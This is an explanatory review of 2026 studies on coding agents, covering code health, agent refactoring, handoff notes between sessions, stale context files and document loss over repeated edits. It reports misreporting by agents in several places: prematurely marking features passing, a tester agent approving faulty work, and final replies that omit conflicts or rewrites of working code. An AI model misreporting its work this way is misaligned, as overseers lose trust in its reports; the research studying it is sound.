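*Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studied a different task, in which Qwen3-Coder wrote tests for 24,620 competition programs, including the same 5,000 in Python. The researchers measured the tests by mutation score, the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests detect. For Java, the median score rose from about 35 percent for the least healthy programs to 95 percent for the healthiest. But across all the programs, the correlation between CodeHealth and mutation score was only 0.21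 for Java and 0.34 for C++. For Python, the correlation was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for program length.

Better tests would help later agents, but Wirdemann and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, which wrote each set of tests in a single attempt and could not run them. Their mutation scores also exclude tests that failed to run. So far, tidiness has affected success most clearly for smaller models working on competition programs. The results for Claude fit the evidence from agents' own code, where measures of structure did not predict failure.

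### Reviewing code in large files

The link between untidy code and higher token use is more consistent. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studied 465 agent-written pull requests for 246 repositories. Four agents reviewed each pull request for problems, and a fifth tried to fix what they found. The researchers repeated this with three models. They pre-registered the study, publicly committing to their hypothesis and analysis before they looked at the results.

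For pull requests of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 6.1 percent fewer tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4.8 percent fewer for Qwen3.6 and 3.5 percent fewer for Claude Sonnet 5. A typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and a typical healthy one 9.7, a difference that corresponds to an estimated 22 to 35 percent fewer tokens.

The reviewing agents used most of the extra tokens to read the code. They took more turns on unhealthy code and usually read more in each turn, but they didn't write more comments. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not judge whether the comments were correct, so they can't say whether reviews of unhealthy code were also worse.

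File size may account for the whole effect. The median file in the unhealthy group had 2,146 lines, compared with 128 in the healthy group. Once the researchers adjusted for file size, CodeHealth was no longer clearly related to cost for any model. An agent could read at most 500 lines at a time, so it needed more steps to find what it needed in a long file.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues argue that poor design raises the cost through file size, because badly organised code tends to collect in large files. That is plausible, but a long file of generated code or data would also cost more to read without being badly designed, and their data can't separate the effect of poor design from that of length alone. Either way, fixing smells without shortening the files might save little.

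They also acknowledge that every study they cite to validate CodeHealth, or to link it to AI tools, has at least one author from CodeScene, as does their own. The independent evidence they cite includes a study by Ramirez and Ekler (2025), which compared the Maintainability Index with agents' success on SWE-bench issues. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was 0.10 in one harness and 0.44 in another. How much tidiness matters may therefore depend on how the harness searches and reads code.

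### Splitting a 17,155-line file

In *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring*, a Thoughtworks technologist who owned a 150,000-line application had Claude refactor its overgrown data file step by step. After each step, a fresh agent made the same small change, and the technologist recorded the cost and then discarded the change. The change let users "watch" an item, stop watching it and list the items they were watching. The agent had to make it by copying the patterns already in the file.

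| Stage | Lines in the largest file | Lines in total | Input tokens for the change | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 | 1,705 |
| After extracting repeated code | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 | 2,036 |
| Before the final split | 7,225 | 16,553 | 107,205 | 2,453 |
| After the final split | 3,695 | 16,608 | 27,360 | 2,113 |

Input tokens fell by 83 percent, although the code barely shrank. Nearly all the reduction came from splitting the code into 19 files by subject, so that the agent could tell which ones it needed. Splitting the file at random points would probably have helped much less, because the agent would have had to search through the pieces. Extracting repeated code didn't reduce tokens by itself, although the author thinks it made the split easier. The agent's change was about the same size as before and took no less time to make.

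At Claude Sonnet 5's prices, the saving was about 40 cents per change. The author didn't count the tokens used for the refactoring but estimates that it took at most five million. If it took five million, and all tokens are counted equally, the refactoring would save as many tokens as it used after about 38 similar changes.

The experiment covers one simple task in one unusually large file of one application. The author measured each stage once and estimated the tokens from the agent's own list of what it had read. The article doesn't report whether each version of the change worked. It gives good reason to split a huge file that agents often have to open, but doesn't show that changes across a whole program would take 83 percent fewer tokens.

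### Can agents do the tidying?

If agents could restructure code reliably, a team could have them tidy up regularly, as Lopopolo's team does. Claude did not restructure code well in the Thoughtworks experiment. It edited the file with search-and-replace scripts that often got the indentation wrong, and it skipped the most valuable step until the author noticed more than six hours later. Its plan also followed the author's prompt closely, and the author concluded that a person has to guide the choice of refactorings.

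*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tested how much an agent's refactoring benefits from guidance. It used the same 24,620 competition programs as Wirdemann and colleagues, and an agent running Qwen3-Coder refactored each one twice. In one run, the agent had to find and fix maintainability problems using its own judgement. In the other, it could use a CodeScene tool that listed the code smells, their locations and the CodeHealth score, and it was told to continue until no smells were left. The agent could not see the programs' tests in either run.

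With the general request, the agent mostly changed names. Renaming variables made up 41 percent of its refactoring operations in Java and 57 percent in Python. With the tool, it moved part of a long function into a new function far more often. The share of these operations rose from 6 to 45 percent in Java and from 5 to 24 percent in Python.

| | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, general request | 62.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
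| Tests passed, with the tool | 59.8% | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| Tests passed and score rose, general request | 17.6% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Tests passed and score rose, with the tool | 42.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |

The tool raised the share of successful refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points, but it also made the agent break more programs and use three to five times as many tokens. CodeHealth was both the agent's target and the measure of success, so some of the gain may mean only that the agent learned to score well on CodeHealth. The agent also replaced some problems with others. In Java, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825, because the agent split up long functions and then had to pass all their data between the pieces.

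On the worst code, the agent was less likely to succeed with the tool than without it, because it attempted larger changes and broke more programs. This happened below a CodeHealth score of about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java and 7.1 in Python, though these thresholds are rough because few of the programs scored that low. Hagatulah and colleagues suggest that people may need to improve the worst files before handing them to an agent.

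Tests would probably make such changes safer. The agents that cleaned up public projects for the SonarSource experiment had a list of specific problems and ran the tests after each module. They removed 72 to 88 percent of the flagged problems in real programs of 55,000 to 133,000 lines, though they didn't change a few of the largest and most tangled pieces of code. Prompts that ask for clean code can prevent some of the mess, as SlopCodeBench showed, but they don't repair code that is already messy.

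GPT-5.1 largely settled on a version when it was asked to tidy the same code repeatedly, rather than rewriting it indefinitely. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked the model to make 230 Java files more readable, then repeated the request on its output, for five rounds in all. It left 45 percent of lines unchanged in the first round and 92 percent in the fifth. Its changes also tapered off when the researchers first removed all the comments or replaced the names with meaningless ones. When asked to concentrate on names, it sometimes switched back and forth between them.

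Most of the useful work therefore seems to happen in the first round or two, and each further round adds a small risk of breaking something. As the code became more readable, the average file also grew from 58 to 73 lines of code, partly because the model split it into more functions. Peitek and colleagues did not test whether another agent could work more easily with the new versions.

In the first round, the model also deleted almost all the comments on individual lines of code. The files came from a collection of well-known algorithms, so a reader could look up most of what was lost. In a working project, such a comment may be the only record of why a line is there.

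## How much do handoff notes save the next agent?

A comment can record why one line is there, but an agent taking over an unfinished task also needs to know what its predecessor was trying to do, what it had checked and what it planned to do next. In late 2025, engineers at Anthropic described a harness that has the agent write this down in every session. In 2026, KC and Budathoki measured how much such notes save the next agent.

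### Files that connect one session to the next

The harness was meant to prevent two failures seen when Claude Opus 4.5 worked over many context windows on a short request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai chat website. In some sessions, the model tried to build everything at once and left half-built, undocumented features. In later sessions, it declared the job done too early because it had no list of what was missing.

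In the new design, the first session prepares the project for the later ones. This "initializer" expands the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the chat website, and marks them all as failing. Each entry includes steps for testing the feature. For the "New Chat" button, the steps include opening the main page, clicking the button and checking that a new conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer uses the same model and tools as the later sessions and differs only in its opening instructions.

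| File | What it tells the next session |
|---|---|
| Feature list | Everything the product must do, and which features work so far |
| Progress file | What earlier sessions did |
| History in git, a tool that records each saved version | What changed at each step, and which version to return to if a change goes wrong |
| Start-up script | How to run the program |

Each later session starts with the same routine:

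1. Check which folder it is in, because it may edit files only there.
2. Read the progress file and the latest commit messages.
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that doesn't work yet.
4. Start the program and test its basic functions. For the chat website, the agent opens a new chat, sends a message and checks that a reply arrives.

The agent runs this test before it builds anything because the previous agent may have left a fault that the notes don't mention. Starting a new feature on a broken program would probably make the problem worse. The agent then works on only one feature. Before it stops, it commits the code with a descriptive message, updates the progress file, and leaves the program ready for a developer to build on without cleaning up first.

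Anthropic's engineers also tried to stop agents from damaging the feature list. An agent may change only the field that records whether a feature passes, and its instructions forbid removing or rewriting the tests. The engineers stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a file of ordinary formatted text.

Marking a feature as passing can mislead the next session if nobody tested it properly. Claude tended to mark features as complete after running small tests or sending requests directly to the server, and missed that they didn't work for a user. It found many more of these bugs once it had browser tools and instructions to test the site as a person would. But it could not see the browser's built-in alert windows, and features that relied on them remained more prone to bugs.

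The engineers report large improvements but give no success rates, and they don't compare the harness with versions that lack one of the files. Such gaps are common. Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 repositories and 57 publications for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* and found very little proper measurement. The exception he cites is a comparison of eight harnesses that ran the same model on the same 25 tasks, with success rates from 68 to 88 percent. The best harness completed five more tasks than the worst, but the comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

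### One frozen repository, four kinds of record

KC and Budathoki tested the record separately from the rest of the harness. They had Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, work on their 75 tasks, and copied the files at up to three points in each run. The first was after the agent's first edit to the source code, the second after its first test result following an edit, and the third after its first edit in response to a failed test. Every task had the first two points, but only 31 had the third, for a total of 181 handoff points.

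A successor then continued from each copy four times, each time with a different record of the earlier work:

- **Files only:** the frozen files and the original task, with no account of what the predecessor did.
- **Raw trace:** the full log of the predecessor's commands, their output and its edits.
- **Summary:** a free-form account that a model wrote from the log.
- **Structured note:** an account with fixed fields.

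All four runs had the same files, task and successor, so any difference between them had to come from the record or from chance. The successors were Qwen, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2 24B. Each was run with four records at each of 181 points, for a total of 2,172 runs.

The structured note has fourteen fields, and software fills in half of them from the logs. Suppose the task is to charge more for heavy express parcels in the delivery-fee function shown earlier. A note in this format could look like this:

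```
FROM THE LOGS
Repository state:    source code changed
Changed files:       shop/fees.py
Other files left:    try_fees.py
Last check:          pytest tests/test_fees.py
Result:              1 failed, 6 passed
Evidence:            fee(25, False) gave 45, expected 30
Status:              unfinished

FROM THE MODEL
Problem:             express parcels over 20 kg should cost 45
Work done:           changed the fee for all parcels over 20 kg
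Observed:            heavy express parcels now cost 45
Failures:            heavy standard parcels also cost 45
Uncertain:           whether other code relies on the fee of 30
Rollback:            put 30 back for standard parcels
Next step:           check for express in this branch, rerun tests
```

Someone who had only the files would find 45 in the code and a scratch script beside it. They would have to read the task, run the tests and work out the failure again to tell whether the higher fee for standard parcels was a mistake or part of the request.

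### Less work, but few more unfinished tasks solved

KC and Budathoki measured effort in agent events and prompt tokens. An agent event is one action by the model or one result from a tool. Prompt tokens measure all the text the model receives over the whole run, including repeats.

| Successor | Record | Solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
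| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Qwen | Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Qwen | Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Files only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
| Gemma | Summary | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 million |
| Gemma | Structured note | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
| Devstral | Files only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
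| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral | Structured note | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Every kind of record saved work for every successor. Median events fell by 20 to 59 percent and median prompt tokens by 42 to 63 percent. The savings in events were smaller when KC and Budathoki compared runs from the same handoff point instead of comparing group medians, but all nine 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero. For Gemma with structured notes, the medians differ by 20 percent, but the interval for the matched runs is 1 to 18 percent. For Devstral with the raw trace, the medians differ by 58 percent and the interval is 22 to 45 percent. A few long runs can pull the average saving down, because events can fall by at most 100 percent but can increase several times over.

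When the researchers ran 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each, median events again fell by 43 to 59 percent.

The effect on the share of tasks solved is less certain. The raw trace raised it by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, and the notes raised it by 1.1 to 10.5. With the notes, only Devstral's gains were statistically significant. With the trace, the gains for Qwen and Gemma passed the usual threshold, but would not after a simple correction for nine comparisons. The tests also treat the 181 points as independent, although each task supplied two or three of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

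It also matters which tasks the extra successes came from, because a successor that received correct code could succeed by leaving it alone. Adding up the results for all three successors gives the following net gains over files only:

| State of the frozen code | Runs with each record | Raw trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 330 | +23 | +6 | +10 |
| Already correct | 183 | +15 | +17 | +16 |
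| Had broken something | 30 | +12 | +6 | +3 |

On unfinished work, the main reason to write a handoff note, the two kinds of note together added 16 solved tasks in 660 runs, or 2.4 percentage points. More than half of their total gain came from successors not breaking code that was already correct. Devstral accounts for most of that. It ended with a wrong answer in 14 of the 61 cases where it started from correct code with only the files, compared with one case when it had a summary.

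This makes sense because the successor's prompt contains the original bug report, while the files contain edits of unknown quality. A record that the relevant test passed after the last edit gives the successor a reason to check the work and stop. The structured note also has a field for whether the work is finished. If the software filled in this field using the official tests, the note would contain information no real predecessor could have. However, the summaries had no such field and protected correct code just as well.

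The notes therefore mostly save effort and prevent needless changes. They do much less to help an agent finish a task it could not have finished from the files alone. This supports the view that handoff debt is largely extra work for the next agent, at least for tasks of this size.

### Why an 87,000-character trace saves tokens

The median first prompt had 7,200 characters with only the files, about 10,000 with either kind of note, and 87,000 with the raw trace. Yet the trace halved the total number of prompt tokens for Qwen. The reason is that a language model doesn't remember the previous turn, so the harness sends the whole conversation again every time the model acts. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each turn adds *g* more, the total over *n* turns is roughly:

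$$\text{total prompt tokens} \approx nP + \frac{gn^2}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so halving the turns cuts it to a quarter. Take Qwen as an example and assume four characters per token. The first prompt is then about 1,800 tokens with only the files and 21,750 with the trace. Its medians of 99 and 41 events correspond to about 50 and 20 turns, because most actions are followed by a tool's output. If each turn adds 1,200 tokens, the totals are:

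- **Files only:** 50 × 1,800 + 1,200 × 50² / 2 = 1.59 million
- **Raw trace:** 20 × 21,750 + 1,200 × 20² / 2 = 0.68 million

The measured medians were 1.63 million and 0.81 million. The figure of 1,200 comes from fitting the first total, so only the second tests the formula, and the formula's prediction for it is reasonably close.

By the same arithmetic, a trace of about 270,000 characters would use as many tokens as it saved if the successor still had 20 turns of work to do. One in ten of the raw-trace prompts had more than 150,000 characters, and the longest had 471,000. An agent that works for a whole day would leave a much longer log, so it needs a way to shorten what it passes on.

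Qwen used the fewest tokens with the summary, even though it took more turns than with the trace. Devstral used the fewest with the trace, because the notes saved it far fewer turns. The totals leave out the tokens used to produce the notes, but these were few by comparison. A model read the log once and could write at most 1,600 tokens, while a note saved Qwen about a million.

### Handoffs after a failed test

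Successors given only the files needed the most events when they took over after a failed test. KC and Budathoki attribute this to the test evidence missing from the files. Qwen's median was 122 events, compared with 101 after the first edit and 93 after the first test result. Gemma and Devstral also needed the most events after a failed test, at 63 and 191.

Part of this difference may arise because only tasks in which the predecessor failed a test have such a handoff point, and those tasks are probably harder than the rest. Comparing records at the same handoff point avoids this problem. After a failed test, the raw trace raised the share of solved tasks by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. These effects are large, but they amount to only four and six extra tasks out of 31. Gemma solved two more tasks with the trace and two fewer with the summary.

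Structured notes had less effect when the handoff came after the first edit. With them, Qwen solved the same number of tasks and Gemma solved one fewer. By then, the previous agent had changed some code but had no test result, so it had learned little that the next agent could not get from the files. A team that can choose when an agent writes its notes would therefore gain most by having it write them after each test, especially after a failure.

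A record also includes only what the previous agent noticed. This may be why Jin and colleagues' agents did no better when they kept their full conversations from earlier bugs. As far as the agents knew, they had finished each bug, so the conversations may not have contained any warning about the faults they left behind.

### How a note can mislead

KC and Budathoki read individual runs and found three ways a record failed. Some notes told the overall story but left out an exact test command or a warning that the successor needed. Some successors trusted the predecessor's explanation without checking it and continued along an unproductive path. Raw traces included too much, so a successor could spend effort separating abandoned ideas from useful evidence.

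Three cases show that the format of a handoff can decide whether the successor succeeds. In one task from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, only the successor with a structured note succeeded. The note identified a bug in how Sphinx handled inherited attributes, named the relevant test and explained what was uncertain about the predecessor's partial fix. In another Sphinx task, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the successors with the trace and the summary both succeeded, but the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed its checks, and the successor with that note failed. Each successor was run only once, so luck may have played a part.

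Fixed fields prompt the writer to record things it might otherwise leave out, such as doubts and failed checks. But the writer may also leave out a clue that doesn't fit any field. An added free-text field could hold such clues, though the experiment did not include one.

On unfinished work, Gemma solved 19 of 110 tasks with only the files, 18 with structured notes and 17 with summaries. These differences are too small to prove that the notes did harm, but they suggest that a weak note can hurt as much as it helps.

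The successors had instructions to verify what they read, so the results apply to notes that come with such a warning. Without it, an agent might save even more work when the note is right and waste more when it is wrong.

### How far the results extend

All three successors were open models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Devstral solved the fewest tasks when given only the files and gained the most from a record, which suggests that a record adds fewer solved tasks for stronger models. The savings in effort don't follow this pattern, since notes reduced events most for Qwen, which solved the most tasks when given only the files.

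The tasks would take a human programmer four hours at most, and each run had a single handoff. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely over many sessions. Notes could be more valuable there, because no successor could reread everything. They could also be less reliable, because each note would depend partly on earlier ones.

The notes also differed from those in Anthropic's harness because a model wrote them from the log after the interruption, when it could not run another test or tidy up. Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude 4 models instead includes an instruction for an agent nearing its context limit to save its progress before the context window refreshes. An agent that writes notes before it stops can also finish a half-made edit or record a reason missing from the log, so its notes may be more useful than the ones in the experiment.

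KC and Budathoki also did not have successors start again from the original files, which would have shown whether the inherited edits helped at all. Their data on the predecessors allow a rough comparison. Predecessors had a median of 107 events with Qwen, 49 with Gemma and 167 with Devstral. As successors given only the files that Qwen left, the same models had medians of 99, 49 and 175. If the predecessors' figures describe complete runs, as their size suggests, half-finished work without a record saved almost nothing compared with starting afresh.

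### Compaction and the full log

When an agent's context window is filling up, its work can continue through compaction or a context reset. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. In a context reset, a fresh agent starts with an empty window and a handoff note. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) compares the two. Compaction preserves continuity, but an agent that tends to stop early as its window fills may still do so. A reset fixes that problem, but it uses more tokens, adds delay and makes the new agent completely dependent on the note.

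After Opus 4.5 made resets unnecessary, the same harness used only compaction. The work no longer passed to a new agent, but the model still had to continue from a summary of work it could no longer see. Anthropic had warned in its 2025 post that compaction "doesn't always pass perfectly clear instructions to the next agent".

Summarizing is difficult because the model must do it before anyone knows which details later steps will need. A command that looks trivial when the model writes the summary may later explain a failure. Anthropic describes the same problem in its introduction to a later post on agent memory, where Claude must choose what to remember "before it knows what's next". Trimming, in which the harness deletes selected material such as old tool outputs, also has this problem.

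One solution is to keep everything but show the model only part of it. Managed Agents, the hosted service that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, records every event of a session in a log outside the context window. The harness can fetch any stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular edit. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. *Building an internal agent* describes a simpler version, in which the agent keeps its old context as a file and can look up details missing from the summary. It reports that this works quite well, but that most of the company's workflows don't need large context windows.

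A searchable log could combine the strengths of the records that KC and Budathoki compared, because the successor could start from a short note and check the trace only when the note left something unclear, as in the pytest case. Their experiment gave successors either the whole trace or none of it, so it didn't measure how much a searchable log would save.

Larger context windows reduce the need for compaction, but a model may use a long history poorly. The programmer's blog slhck.info (2026) describes "context rot", in which a model gets worse at using a relevant detail when many other tokens surround it, well before the window is full. Anthropic therefore recommends finding the smallest set of informative tokens that will produce the desired result. But in the handoff experiment, all three successors solved the most tasks with the raw trace, which was nearly nine times as long as the notes.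 At about 22,000 tokens, the trace's extra detail seems to have helped more than its clutter hurt.

Most other evidence on compaction is anecdotal. In *Surviving the 200k-Token Lobotomy*, Schwartz reports that an agent which kept its state in files went through two compactions of about 230,000 tokens during one task without losing a step, but he did not run the same task without the files. Anthropic's tools have also changed since the 2025 design. Claude once depended on its context file for memory and guidance, but *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, from Anthropic, lists several newer ways to carry context between sessions, including a separate memory.

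### Passing work between different agents

Agents with different roles also hand work to each other during a project. In the harness from March 2026, one agent expanded a request of up to four sentences into a product plan, a second built the product, and a third tested it. They communicated through files. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would make and how to check it, and the tester revised the proposal until they agreed. Their agreement for one stage of a program for designing video games contained 27 criteria.

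The engineer deliberately made the planner's document less detailed, because any technical detail the planner got wrong would carry through to everything the builder did later. The tester's reports had to be much more exact, and Anthropic says they were specific enough for the builder to act on without further investigation. They served the same purpose as the failed check in a structured note.

In early runs, the tester also failed to report real faults to the builder. It found them, then persuaded itself that they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read the tester's logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable.

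The full harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, whose game didn't respond to the controls. The two runs also differed in planning, testing and total effort, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the written agreements contributed. In the version that used Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the separate stages, and the tester checked the work only once, at the end.

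KC and Budathoki measured more directly what happens when one model picks up another model's work. They repeated their experiment with Gemma and Devstral as predecessors as well as Qwen, which produced 510 handoff points and 6,120 runs. The raw trace reduced median events in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor. Structured notes reduced Devstral's median events by 29 percent when it took over from Qwen, 27 percent when it took over from Gemma and 21 percent when it took over from Devstral itself.

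Devstral gained no more from its own notes than from those of other models. The three predecessors stopped at different places, though, and left different amounts of work behind. Devstral's own runs were more than three times as long as Gemma's and reached the point after a failed test 40 times, compared with Gemma's 14. Testing whether models understand their own notes better than others' would require several models to write notes about the same frozen files.

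## Do notes, instructions and documents stay true as agents rewrite them?

A handoff note covers one unfinished task, and the next agent can check much of it by running a test. Context files, project documents and stored advice last much longer. Agents may read them in hundreds of sessions and edit them in any of those sessions. Such text can be wrong from the start, go stale as the code changes, lose facts through repeated rewriting, or grow so long that agents miss the important parts.

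### How closely agents follow context files

A false line does no harm if agents ignore it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects. Each agent attempted every task both without a context file and with one generated by its own setup command. For the 138 tasks, each agent also attempted them with the file the project's developers had written.

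The machine-written files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and by 2 points on the other tasks. They raised costs by 20 percent on SWE-bench and 23 percent on the other tasks. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19 percent. Chance could explain each of these changes in success, but the developers' files did significantly better than the machine-written ones. The length of a file made no significant difference.

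The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. But descriptions of the project's folders didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found instead that average completion time and average output tokens both fell by about 20 percent with a context file. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two agents over 288 runs on three projects and found no measurable effect on success, because the agents mostly failed for lack of skill rather than information. But one project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt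 without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. These differences could be chance, since there were only five tasks. Still, they suggest that a context file saves work when it contains a fact that agents would otherwise discover slowly, and adds work when it gives them more to do.

### Text that was never true

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are, taken from the context files of more than 3,000 open-source projects. They estimate that 2.2 percent were wrong, similar to the rate in READMEs, the introductory documents that developers write for people. More than half of the errors had been there from the start. Some referred to folders from a planned layout that nobody had built.

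Rules were much less reliable. The context files included 184 checkable rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18 percent) the day they were written, and in 26 of those cases all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One rule banned the encoding/json library from business code that already imported it in 107 places. Another banned MUI, an interface library, because the team was removing it.

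Such rules describe the architecture a team wants. A person who noticed that the code conflicted with a rule would probably ask a colleague, but an agent working alone has to guess which of the two reflects what the team intends.

Agents can also write skills, which are instructions that an agent loads when it needs them for a particular kind of task. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one session wrote skills and a fresh session then attempted the task with them. In all three setups, the second session scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than agents with no skills. Skills that people wrote and selected raised the score by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

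*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found neither harm nor significant gain from generated skills across 56 tasks and nine model configurations. A control text of the same length worked about as well as the skill. On easier tasks, the skills mostly repeated information the model already had, and on moderately hard ones they contained conflicting advice. Skills written by people aren't always useful either. When *SkillLearnBench* (2026) reused some skills from the selected set tested in *SkillsBench*, agents rarely opened certain ones and succeeded just as often without them.

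An agent can also write down something false about its own situation and then act on it in later sessions. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 called this "context poisoning" when it happened during a long video game. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recorded 118 agent failures in a personal repository of plain-text documents that three agent tools edited daily for six weeks. In 20 of these failures, an agent stated a wrong fact. After 10 of those 20, the same kind of failure happened again despite a fix.

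### Text that goes stale as the code changes

Many repositories contain stale references, but few references in any one file are stale. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on the context files of 356 repositories. It flagged stale references in 23.0 percent of the repositories, though only 32 of the 50 flags they inspected were clearly genuine. It flagged 1.3 percent of the references that had been correct when the file was new.

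Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 correct statements about paths for a median of 1.7 months, and 2.6 percent went stale, a median of 20 days after being written. Developers or their agents fixed 61 percent of the stale statements, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

Xu and Wu (2026) tested what agents do with an outdated convention in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently followed one convention and the context file prescribed another. For example, the code recorded messages with Python's logging system, while the file prescribed `print`. Each convention appeared in the code of some projects and in the context file of others, so an agent's own preferences could not decide the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex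 with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those runs, the project's original tests then failed.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives the two kinds of information. The harness presents the context file as an instruction, but the code arrives only as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, the model ranks an outdated description of the code in the context file above the code itself.

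Outdated paths and commands do less damage. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three stale lines from active projects: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix bugs in these projects with each line left stale, corrected or removed. Across 732 runs, they fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

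The stale test command named a folder that no longer existed, and the agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. They usually passed the output through a second command that shortened it, so the system reported success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. Sonnet recovered, but it typically needed 7.8 tool calls, compared with 5.8 when it had the corrected command.

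The agents used the stale procedure in 55 of 80 runs and the stale location in none, because no task needed the file at that location. A stale line caused a problem only if an agent needed it for a task. No agent corrected a context file in any run, so every later session that needed a stale line would face the same problem.

Outdated conventions and design descriptions are more dangerous than outdated paths, and harder to find automatically. If an agent's notes point to a folder that no longer exists, the agent eventually gets an error or an empty result and looks elsewhere. If the notes tell it to use `print` statements in a project that now uses logging, nothing fails, so nothing prompts the agent to doubt the instruction. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that in one complex project, outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring.

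### What agents leave out of their reports

Later agents can't rely on their predecessors to report such problems. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of the 80 final replies that Xu and Wu collected, although it rewrote working code in 20 of those runs. Mehtiyev and colleagues found 133 runs in which an agent used an outdated path, and the agent's final reply named the problem in only 21 of them. None of the replies suggested correcting the context file.

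Agents also write commit messages and pull request descriptions. Each describes one past change, so it doesn't go stale like a context file, but it can be wrong from the start. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies descriptions that don't match the change and warns that agents could produce misleading explanations in large numbers because nobody oversees them as they write. A successor that reads the project's history to learn why the code changed could take such an explanation as fact.

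### What repeated rewriting loses

Suppose a file of notes contains 100 facts, and each rewrite keeps any given fact with a probability of 98 percent, independently of the others. After 50 rewrites, the expected share of facts left is:

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

Luck would make little difference to the total. Nearly every such file would end up with between 27 and 46 of its 100 facts.

Suppose instead that each rewrite has a 2 percent chance of ruining the whole file and otherwise changes nothing. The average is still 36 percent, but after 50 rewrites about 36 percent of files are intact and the rest are useless. The average loss per rewrite therefore doesn't show how likely a given file is to be reliable.

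Real losses come mostly in sudden drops, as Laban, Schnabel and Neville found in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026). They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and programming, and wrote pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them back into one file in date order. Each edit took place in a separate session. After ten pairs, they compared the result with the original, using a measure designed for each kind of document.

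The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25 percent of the content over these 20 edits. About 80 percent of the loss across models came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. GPT 5.4 had at least one such drop in 55 percent of its runs.

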